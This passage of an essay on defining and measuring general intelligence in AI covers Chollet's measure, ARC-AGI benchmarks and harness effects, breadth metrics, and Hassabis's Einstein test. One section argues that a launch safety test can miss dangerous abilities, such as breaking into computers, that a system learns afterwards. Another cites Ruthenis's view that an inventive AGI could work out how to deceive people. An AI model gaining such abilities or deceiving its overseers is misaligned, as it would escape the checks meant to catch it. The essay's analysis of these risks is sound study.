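Notes and tools last longer. After its first week of customs work, the system could save a page of rules or write a program that narrows down the possible codes. The model itself hasn't changed, so the skill is lost if somebody deletes the files, and the system has to open them when they're needed. But people can read the notes and correct them.

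The third option is to change the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. With enough further training, it could recognise a set without looking anything up. But people can't easily read what it has learned or remove a single mistake. Training a network on new material can also damage its older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A system might use all three. One commenter on Ruthenis's essay expected language models to learn new subjects by searching the web and experimenting, then store the results in a memory of past events. Eventually, the models would train further on those memories, much as people turn facts into skills.

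Kriuk (2026) writes in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that today's large models adapt to new tasks mainly through prompting, retrieval (fetching relevant documents) and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). He objects that people still choose the wording of the prompt, the documents and the training settings, so "the human has been moved, not removed". He adds that a model's structure stays fixed however well it performs. For example, a language model doesn't turn into a decision tree, a simple series of yes-or-no questions, when it meets a problem that a decision tree would suit better.

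Kriuk's book is an independent monograph, and this part of its argument concerns how people build and adapt models, not how much those models learn in use. If he is right, deployed systems can learn within a session and from stored material, but lasting changes to the model still depend largely on people. His objection about structure is weaker, because a human brain doesn't turn into a decision tree either, and a model that can write and run programs can build one when it needs it. People also don't have to make all the choices he lists, since a system that writes its own notes and decides when to consult them chooses its own documents.

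### What a test at launch can't show

If a system can gain abilities after launch, a test at launch measures only what it can do at that point. Suppose that ten of the 100 tasks for System B are dangerous, such as breaking into computers, and that B passes a safety test at launch because it can do none of them. Over the next thirty days, it learns 50 of the 60 tasks it couldn't do. If those 50 were chosen at random, they would include about eight of the dangerous ones, and the chance that they would include none would be about one in 75 billion. Learning isn't random, and B's owners could withhold the material it would need to learn the dangerous tasks, but its score of zero at launch doesn't show that they have.

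Freezing a model's weights keeps a test of its abilities informative for longer, but the model can still gain abilities by finding instructions or tools that didn't exist when it was tested, or by writing notes for its later sessions. Looking inside the machine can't easily replace testing. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

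Patel also argues that copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they have learned, which human workers can't do. If a thousand copies each learn one job and then merge, the merged system can do a thousand jobs, although nobody has tested any copy on more than one. Abilities that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, someone who can write both persuasive messages and computer viruses is more of a threat than someone who can write only one of them.

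Sutskever now puts more weight on releasing AI gradually, partly because people find it hard to imagine systems they haven't seen. Patel argues that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. This is a good argument for continuing to test after launch, as long as the early failures are small enough to survive and people can correct them faster than new ones appear. Correcting failures fast enough is harder when a system learns quickly, because its abilities may have changed by the time its owners have dealt with the last failure.

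### How near one ability lies to another

How long a launch test stays informative depends on how much more the system has to learn before it can do something dangerous. Some abilities are so close that learning one gives you the other. Someone who can drive a blue car can already drive a red one, because both require the same steering, braking and judgement of traffic. To make a machine that could drive only blue cars, a builder would have to add something to stop it from driving red ones.

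At the other extreme, a program can play perfect tic-tac-toe without being able to do anything else. It only has to search a few thousand positions, which doesn't enable it to learn other skills, such as driving. Programs that play much harder games can be just as limited. AlphaGo couldn't have phoned a human opponent at night to make him play worse the next day, because it had no knowledge of telephones, sleep or people, and no way of acquiring any.

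Most pairs of abilities lie between these extremes. The distance isn't always the same in both directions. A person who can do long division can already subtract, but a person who can subtract may need weeks to learn long division. The distance also depends on how the system does the first task. A chess player who works by general reasoning is closer to being able to plan a military campaign than a program that searches through moves, even if the program plays better chess.

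This question matters for proposals to make AI safe by giving it only useful abilities. A locksmith and a burglar both need to know how to open a lock without its key, and Ruthenis thinks many abilities are related in this way. He argues that nobody could build an AGI that can engineer nanotechnology but can't deceive people, any more than one that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Inventing new technology requires working with unfamiliar ideas and planning towards a goal, and he thinks a system that can do this could also work out how to deceive people.

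People can misjudge the distance between two abilities in either direction. They may overestimate it, because tasks as different as sailing and forging have a lot in common. But cfoster0, a commenter on the essay, points to a long series of errors of the opposite kind. People once thought that playing strategic games, doing mathematics or understanding language required some core of general ability, and then programmers found separate ways to do each of them. The locksmith and AlphaGo examples show that the distance varies, so testers have to estimate it for each pair of abilities.

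### Is generality all or nothing?

Ruthenis claims that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, with nothing in between. He mainly compares it to the universal Turing machine, since a computer that falls just short of universality can't do everything a universal one can. Much like Hassabis, he thinks human understanding is universal in the same way, because people can form a concept of any mathematical object and use it to solve problems.

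Ruthenis illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. If you had forgotten the game, and someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think, you would probably easily beat a machine that moves at random. He argues that you could see from the rules that the centre square is valuable, so you wouldn't have to discover good moves by blind trial and error, even in your head. For him, general intelligence is the ability to use a completely new concept without first practising with it. He thought that the language models of 2023 combined a vast stock of ready-made methods but couldn't create new ones.

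Ruthenis allows that a generally intelligent system may have to "grow" into its intelligence, as humans did when they lived by hunting and gathering for thousands of years after reaching modern brain size. A new AGI might have little computing power available for general reasoning, or might rarely use it. He thinks such a weak AGI would be very hard to distinguish from an advanced system without general intelligence. Even if it learned a new game, the game might resemble others it knew. Founding a new science would show that it had general intelligence, but he fears that by then it would be too powerful to control.

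Cfoster0 replies that the threshold for a universal computer is very low. A machine with a single type of instruction can pass it, and passing it doesn't make useful programs any easier to find. On this view, humans differ from other animals mostly in the knowledge they have gradually accumulated through language and culture. Ruthenis answers that culture is useful only to a mind that can already plan with any new concept. He also argues that if people weren't fully general, some animals would succeed by methods we could never understand. Cfoster0 points out that animal behaviour did baffle people at first, and that they came to understand it through work that built up over a long time.

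Cfoster0 has the stronger argument here. A universal computer can be useless without a program, so universality alone can't explain a large jump in ability. Ruthenis also concedes that a system with enough ready-made methods would eventually reach full generality, since mastering a hundred board games helps with the next one. He calls this route ruinously inefficient, but it is still gradual. However, culture can't be the whole explanation either, because chimpanzees raised among humans learned some signs but no algebra.

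Another commenter complains that the argument rests on too many assumptions. Ten independent assumptions that are each 90 per cent likely have only a 35 per cent chance of all being true. Ruthenis replies that he has a lot of evidence from human behaviour, but admits he hasn't collected the references. A third commenter proposes measuring how well language models handle unfamiliar problems, and predicts modest scores that rise continuously.

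There may also be a threshold that systems approach gradually. Turing compared minds to a pile of nuclear fuel. He thought that in most minds an idea prompts fewer than one further idea on average, so the process dies out, but that in a few it prompts more than one and may lead to a whole theory. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay suggests similar mathematics. If each idea leads to r further ideas on average, the total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1 and has no limit otherwise.

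| r | Total number of ideas | Ideas in the first two generations | Ideas in the first twenty generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 | 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 1 | no limit | 2 | 20 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 2.1 | 57 |

The threshold at r = 1 appears only in the long run. Over twenty generations, the number of ideas rises smoothly as r increases, and a system just above the threshold does hardly better than one just below it. Ruthenis could therefore be right that there is a threshold even if his critics are also right that ability grows by degrees. The third column matters most for testing a system at launch. After two generations, a system whose ideas will soon die out has produced 1.9 ideas, and a system whose ideas will multiply without limit has produced 2.1.

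## Tests that separate learning from stored ability

A high score doesn't show whether a system learned to do a task or started out with the answers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet writes that developers can give a system any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data.

He describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each paired with a good action. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. With enough stored situations, it can reach any level of skill at the game, but it can do nothing with a situation that resembles none of them.

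Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The same inference fails for Deep Blue because its engineers supplied its knowledge of chess. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless that task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

### Chollet's measure

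Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

The average covers a chosen set of tasks, which he calls the scope, and "value" is the weight that somebody gives each task. The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a job:

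- Prior knowledge is the share of a good solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in ten rounds and a slow one needs a hundred, the formula charges the slow learner for all hundred.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the initial system nor the simplest perfect answer to the training examples supplies.

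Suppose the shortest program that plays a card game well is 1,000 bits long. Two learners reach the same standard, but one starts with much more knowledge of the game. For simplicity, skill and value are both 1, and whatever a learner doesn't get from its builders or from practice counts as generalisation.

| | Prepared learner | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant bits at the start | 700 | 100 |
| Relevant bits from practice | 200 | 300 |
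| Bits left to work out | 100 | 600 |
| Score | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11 | 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 |

The novice scores more than 13 times as high, although the two players' games would look the same to an audience. A system with all 1,000 bits at launch would have nothing left to work out and would score zero. This measure gives no credit for competence at launch, so it is almost the opposite of requiring a system to solve every problem from the start.

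An expert's zero for playing expertly applies only to that task. A tester who wants to know how intelligent the expert is can choose an unfamiliar one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but treats such efficiency as a sign of it. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition either.

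He thinks the choice of scope is subjective, and he sides with LeCun on how specialised people are. His evidence is better than LeCun's chess example. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat surface, a task that resembles navigation. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks differ mainly in how familiar they would have been to our ancestors, so this comes close to the experiment missing from the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis. But it measures how well people already perform, and they might improve quickly with teaching.

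Like Solomonoff's predictor, Chollet's formula isn't computable. A tester can still control its factors by choosing tasks that need little prior knowledge, keeping the tasks secret and limiting practice.

### How a learning test wears out

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only concepts that people acquire very early in life, such as objects and simple geometry. Every puzzle is unique, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

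The test remained unsolved for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Some of this progress may come from stored ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it describes presenting puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as grids of numbers, without naming the test or any colours. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the code that ARC puzzles use. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that little remained to learn during the test.

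The example shows only that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, since a model can know the colour code without knowing the answers to hidden puzzles. That exposure still changes what a score means, because Chollet's formula gives a lower intelligence to a system that reaches the same score with more prior knowledge.

### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a set of small video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, decide what the goal is, then reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

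The designers tried to make sure that neither luck nor familiarity would help. They accepted a level only if random play solved it less than once in 10,000 attempts. They also compared games in pairs, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs.

Only 25 of the 135 games are public. To show how little a public score proves, the foundation released software that scores 100 per cent on all 25 by replaying human moves.

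The score on each level depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Taking fewer actions than the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1 to 5 in a five-level game.

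A player that finishes a game can score lower than one that doesn't, so the result isn't a percentage of games solved. In a game with five levels, a player that matches the baseline on the first three and never finishes the fourth scores 6/15, or 40 per cent, while a player that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. Someone who mainly wants to know what a system can eventually learn would rank the second player higher.

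When the foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The foundation dropped the games that fell short of this. The baseline for each level comes from the middle of the group who finished it, and leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but an average well below 100 is unsurprising given how the foundation chose the games. If general intelligence required a score of 100, many of the human testers would not qualify.

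### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score at release as 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, ARC Prize reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A harness is the software around a model that shows it each situation, carries out its actions and controls what it sees again later. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, this harness uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

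OpenAI had already tested these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. With both features on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

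The two headline scores for Astra also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra does better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With the Standard harness, it does worse with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps a model that reasons briefly puts its ideas in the private text, which the harness discards, and writes fewer of them in its notes.

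TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the improvement is 55 points instead of 92.

### Where the system ends

Astra can be said to learn these games almost perfectly only if its memory counts as part of Astra. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with the memory features switched on.

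Both harnesses are reasonable tests, but OpenAI's shows more about how well a deployed system learns. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and we wouldn't call an intact memory outside help. The customs clerk in the previous section, human or machine, couldn't learn the job without remembering the rules.

Other harnesses do bring in outside knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the model scored 0.0 per cent with or without it. The foundation concludes that such software can contain its designers' understanding of particular games. A good way to tell memory from stored answers is to test the whole system on games its designers have never seen. The Provider Adapter passes that test, since Astra's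 99.9 per cent comes from 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish.

This doesn't rule out stored ability in the model itself. Developers can train a model on thousands of invented games of the same type, and ARC Prize's account of Astra doesn't cover how it was trained. The private games would then still be new to the model, but more familiar to it than to the human testers.

Some agents also write their own tools. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze, then others to handle fights and moving guards. The human testers had no computer to program, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. However, Astra made the tools during the game instead of starting with them.

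The amount of computing allowed also varies. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates an official competition, in which programs play hidden games offline for nine hours on one graphics processor, from tests of companies' models on public games with no such limit. Results from the two can't easily be compared.

ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, so an AI can think for any length of time between them. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. But its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses. Whether Astra learned more efficiently than people therefore depends on whether we measure efficiency by experience or by money.

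ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, so success at them doesn't show that a system could learn to run a school or repair a roof. Showing that would require a test of how broad a range of tasks the system can learn.

### Measuring breadth separately from ability

A system can be broad without being very capable. One way to measure breadth and capability separately is to sort tasks by difficulty and see at which levels the system succeeds.

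Suppose there are 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. A steady agent solves all the tasks at the five easiest levels and none of the others. An erratic agent solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve 50, so we can't tell them apart by their average scores.

The measure starts with capability, the area under a graph of success against difficulty. That is 5 for both agents. It then calculates the spread of their successes:

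spread = √[capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability)]

If each level counts at its midpoint (0.5, 1.5 and so on), the average difficulty of the solved tasks is 2.5 for the steady agent and 5 for the erratic one. The steady agent's spread is √[5 × (5 − 5)] = 0, and the erratic agent's is √[5 × (10 − 5)] = 5. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so it is infinite for the steady agent and 0.2 for the erratic one. An agent that solved only the 50 hardest tasks would have a spread of about 7.1 and a generality of 0.14.

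An agent that solved only the ten easiest tasks would also have infinite generality, so infinite generality doesn't require universal competence. On this measure, a system is less general if it fails easy problems while solving harder ones, but not if it fails only the hard ones. For instance, a program that continues a series of letters by looking for arithmetic progressions may solve some difficult series and miss a simple one that follows another rule.

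The method doesn't require anyone to divide the tasks into subjects, because an agent that neglects a whole subject will fail easy tasks in it. But testers have to decide what counts as easy. They could rank tasks by the amount of memory each requires or by the share of people who fail it, and the two rankings can differ. A machine that multiplies easily but struggles to read clock faces might therefore seem erratic on a scale based on human failure rates, even if its results were consistent on a scale suited to machines.

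### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues take the other approach and choose in advance the ten abilities they test, each worth ten points. In October 2025, they scored GPT-4 at 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 at 57. Newer models have long since replaced both, but GPT-5's results are still instructive because it earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

A system with 5.7 points in every ability would also total 57. A few invented profiles show how systems with the same average can differ in individual abilities.

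| Points in the ten abilities | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in every ability | 6 | 6 |
| 10 in six abilities, 0 in four | 6 | 0 |
| 10 in nine abilities, 0 in one | 9 | 0 |
| 0 in every ability | 0 | 0 |

The first two profiles have the same average, though the second system can't do four kinds of thing at all. The minimum shows this gap, but it gives the third system a zero, the same score as a system that can do nothing. Majumdar's worst-task guarantee does the same.

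Which figure to use depends on whether one ability can make up for another. An assistant that forgets each day's instructions overnight can't compensate by being better at algebra, so an employer who needs both memory and algebra should look at the lowest score. A zero for hearing is irrelevant to a job that never requires it. Publishing all ten scores avoids the choice but provides no single measure of the system's general intelligence.

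### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a number could exist. They call human-like ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with unfamiliar combinations of strengths and weaknesses. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, uses the term "savant systems" for AIs that far exceed people at some things and fall well short at others.

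An image-recognition program can mistake one object for something completely different after a change to the picture that no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics have inferred from such mistakes that the programs understand nothing, but optical illusions fool people too, and we don't take that as proof that people lack general intelligence.

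They are equally sceptical of impressive successes. Language models beat the human average on IQ tests, but these tests are informative about people only because people who do well on them also tend to do well at other things. There is no reason to expect the same correlation in machines. This argument extends Chollet's point about chess to tests that psychologists designed to measure intelligence.

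People have also measured uneven ability, though the size of a gap can depend on the test. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but scored only 13.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, about 35 points below the company's estimate for the average human tester. Changing the harness to restore the model's memory cut the gap to about ten points, so most of the apparent weakness came from the harness.

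*ARC-AGI-3* explains models' uneven abilities by arguing that they reason well in subjects where they have plenty of knowledge and where training can check answers exactly, as in programming. If so, a model's strengths reflect where its developers found suitable training material. Astra's later success at unfamiliar games is evidence against a strict version of this claim, unless its developers had trained it on similar games.

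Uneven abilities, whatever their cause, make any single threshold for general intelligence hard to justify. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 20 in handling unfamiliar objects, a person scores 50 and 70, and the pass mark is 60. With equal weights, the person passes with 60 and the machine fails with 57.5. If mathematics counts for 60 per cent, the same scores give the machine a passing 65 and the person a failing 58. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any model that combines abilities into one score, another model that is about equally plausible will give a very different result.

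A threshold can be useful when a job determines which skills matter. An airline, for example, can require a minimum standard in each skill that flying needs. A threshold for general intelligence isn't tied to a particular job, so its weights depend on somebody's opinion of which abilities are important.

An AI system could become far better than people at most things while still failing at a few that any adult can do, and it might never have the same mix of abilities as we do. People usually expect machines to progress from narrow ability to human level and then beyond it, so they expect a machine that resembles an ordinary person in all its abilities to come before superintelligence. Schneider warns that anyone waiting for such a machine may be caught off guard.

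## How a demanding example tests a claim of generality

Scores on many different tasks are hard to combine, so people who argue about AGI often pick a single hard task instead. A critic names a task, X, and argues that a general intelligence could do X, this system can't, and so this system isn't a general intelligence. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Testers can often check whether the system can do X by giving it the task. Critics also need to show that a general intelligence could do X, but they seldom argue for this.

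The premise also has to hold for people. If general intelligence required the ability to write a great symphony, almost nobody would have it, so a critic can't use that premise against a machine.

### What the example is for

Being able to do a task is a necessary condition for general intelligence if every general intelligence can do it. A system that fails the task is then not generally intelligent, but one that succeeds might not be either. The ability is a sufficient condition if only a general intelligence could do the task, so success proves general intelligence but failure doesn't rule it out. People often confuse the two conditions. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, recalls that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. That would make winning at chess a sufficient condition,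 but Deep Blue showed that it isn't one. It was never a necessary condition either, since many intelligent people play badly.

Solving a particular problem is usually neither necessary nor sufficient for generality, but it can still be evidence. Success supports a claim of generality if general systems are more likely than other systems to solve the problem, and failure then counts against the claim. The strength of the evidence in either case depends on how much the two probabilities of success differ.

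An example can also challenge a proposal. Suppose an engineer plans to reach AGI by building an ever larger chess program, and a critic asks how it would begin to look for a theory of gravity. A chess program needs a list of legal moves and a rule for deciding who has won, and physics supplies neither. The engineer has to point to some part of the design that would supply them, or withdraw the claim that the program would be an AGI. The question is fair even if nobody expects the program to find a theory. A physics student would probably never find a new theory of gravity, but she could say that she would begin by reading what others have tried, looking for places where theory and observation disagree, and working through a simple case.

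A reasonable answer from the engineer describes the abilities the machine would use to find a theory of gravity. It isn't enough to say that the machine will "have the right idea", because that doesn't explain how it would get the idea. But the critic can't demand every step in advance, since an engineer who could list them all would already have the theory.

Even a poor answer shows only that the engineer can't explain the design. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. The early builders of language models might have given a very unconvincing answer if asked how their programs would begin on a legal problem.

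### "You will never make one do X"

In 1950, Turing addressed a family of objections that grant that machines can do everything he had mentioned but deny that anyone will ever make one do X. His examples of X include being kind, having initiative, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

Turing thought that people who claimed a machine could never do X rarely gave reasons and had generalised from the machines they knew. Those machines were ugly, and each did one narrow job and was useless for a slightly different one. But most of them had very little storage, which was enough to explain why their behaviour varied so little. Turing compared the objectors to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The objectors had good evidence that existing machines couldn't do X, but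 they mistook it for evidence about all possible machines.

Some of the examples also had little to do with intelligence. Turing wrote that people might build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. He did take one part of the example seriously, because friendship between a person and a machine may be harder if the machine can't share such pleasures. Others complained that machines can't make mistakes, and Turing was tempted to ask whether machines are any the worse for that.

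In 1842 Ada Lovelace objected that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to think that the Engine could originate anything. That doesn't show that it couldn't. The Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could have done so too, with enough storage and speed and the right program.

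A variant of Lady Lovelace's objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work hadn't grown from a seed that a teacher planted. If people can't show that they meet a standard, it is a poor test of whether machines do. He also argued that the related claim that machines can't surprise us rests on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. The axioms of geometry imply every theorem in a geometry textbook, but finding those theorems took centuries.

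### Beating one machine

The mathematical objection takes its example of a problem machines can't solve from Gödel's theorem and Turing's work on the limits of computers. As with the halting problem, a mathematician can take any given machine and construct a question about it that the machine can't answer correctly. Some people concluded that human minds are superior because they can see the right answer.

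Turing first replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits. He added that someone who catches a machine out in this way has beaten only that machine, without "triumphing simultaneously over all machines", because another machine may answer the question easily.

We can play the same trick on a person by asking Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she says "no", the right answer was "yes", and vice versa. Bob can watch her and then correctly say whether she answered "no", but that doesn't make him more intelligent than Alice, who could make him fail with a question about his own answer. A critic who designs a separate trap for each candidate can make any of them fail, so the results are no use for comparing them.

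### The Einstein test

According to the transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), Demis Hassabis said in February 2026 that he would test for AGI by training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He called this a true test of a "full AGI system" and said that today's systems couldn't pass. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) calls it the "Einstein Test" and quotes him as saying that a system that could do this would be AGI.

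According to that quotation, discovering general relativity would be sufficient to show general intelligence. Hassabis also took current systems' inability to pass the test as a sign that AGI is some way off, but their failure would settle the matter only if discovering the theory were also necessary. But thousands of physicists had access to the same literature in 1911, and almost none of them found the theory.

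Hassabis's definition of AGI could support the stricter reading. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, and heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as stressing "And I mean all." If that covers everything any human has ever done, it includes general relativity, but it also includes Mozart's music, so Einstein wouldn't have qualified as a general intelligence. Hassabis also told his Indian audience that scientific taste, the knack of asking the right question, separates great scientists from good ones, which means that good scientists would fail a test of taste.

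The test is still compatible with the distinction he drew between general and universal intelligence when he disagreed with LeCun. It requires a machine to perform at the level of a genius, but only on general relativity, a single problem that a human solved, so it doesn't require the machine to solve everything.

Hassabis could reply that he is talking about the architecture. He told the same audience that an AGI would have to be capable of everything humans can do with the brain's architecture, and Einstein showed that this architecture can produce general relativity. But if the other physicists' failures don't show that the brain's architecture is incapable of this, one trained model's failure doesn't show that its architecture is incapable either. Suppose each physicist in 1911 had one chance in 10,000 of finding the theory, and each model trained with a given architecture has the same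 chance. A laboratory would have to train about 6,900 models to have a 50% chance of at least one success.

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They count general relativity as a new framework, and list only a question mark for AI's contributions of that kind. They think AI cannot pose the right questions or invent guiding principles for a theory before much evidence is available. That may well be a serious gap, but most human physicists have never contributed a new framework either.

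The categories used by Shalyt and colleagues suggest an easier version of the test. The Schwarzschild metric, which describes space and time around a spherical mass, follows from Einstein's equations, and they place it closer to the new solutions. A tester could first give the 1911 model Einstein's finished equations and ask for that solution. The tester could then give a second copy only Einstein's guiding principles and the mathematics of curved spaces, and ask for the equations. A third copy would get only the library of 1911. Many trained physicists could manage the first stage, so failing it would be more informative than failing the last.

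Even the texts available by 1911 would give the model a good start. Einstein had linked gravity to acceleration in 1907, and his 1911 paper on how gravity bends light would be in the training data unless the tester removed it.

### Models trained on old text

Several developers have trained language models only on old text. One of these models, GPT-1900, comes close to Hassabis's idea. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer first trained it on 22 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from before 1900, and then on physics texts. The developer then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

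GPT-1900 has to work out why the old physics fails, which is an important part of what Einstein did, though much less than producing a replacement. It also gets help that Einstein didn't have, because the developer chose its training examples with hindsight. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations and didn't know which would overturn their theories. By choosing the examples, the developer supplied some of the taste that Hassabis wants to test.

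A larger model, talkie, isn't a candidate for the test because its training data includes text written after general relativity became well known. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Willison (2026) reports that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built it. They taught it to hold a conversation without using modern chat transcripts, which could have brought in modern knowledge.

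Such leaks are a serious problem because one stray textbook could give away the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) looks for them by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and treating correct answers about events after a model's cutoff as signs of a leak. Correct answers about earlier events don't prove that the data are clean, since the model may have read a modern account of them. A model that knows nothing about later wars and elections could still have read a modern page about gravity, so a tester would need to check for leaked physics in particular.

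Hiding the names in a modern model's questions is no substitute for a real training cutoff. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two rival accounts reinterpreted some evidence, in three historical cases and two invented ones. The model was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials with the real names, but in 48 per cent with the names replaced, which is about chance.

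The exception was relativity, where the model was right every time, even without the names. The researchers attribute this to the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable whatever anyone calls the letters. (That formula comes from special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, but general relativity has famous equations too.)

A tester can avoid relying on historical discoveries by inventing a world with different laws of physics, which no textbook describes. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes this approach. But the designer's choices may make the right theory easier to find than it would be in nature.

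Training on old text also limits how able the model can be. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with only 110 million parameters, trained on about 30 million tokens. The researchers trained a copy further on Earth-centred astronomy. The model sometimes produced statements close to the idea that the Earth moves, but did so less often after the extra training. Earth-centred statements were also rare, and fell from 3.3 per cent of outputs to 1.9 per cent.

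We can't learn much about whether a machine could overturn the old theory from a model that can barely express it. The researchers suggest that their model was too small to sustain an explanation over several sentences. GPT-1900 was trained on far more text, but still only a small fraction of the trillions of tokens used to train today's largest models. If a model trained on the text available in 1911 failed the Einstein test, the cause might be too little training text.

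### A company with a billion dollars in revenue

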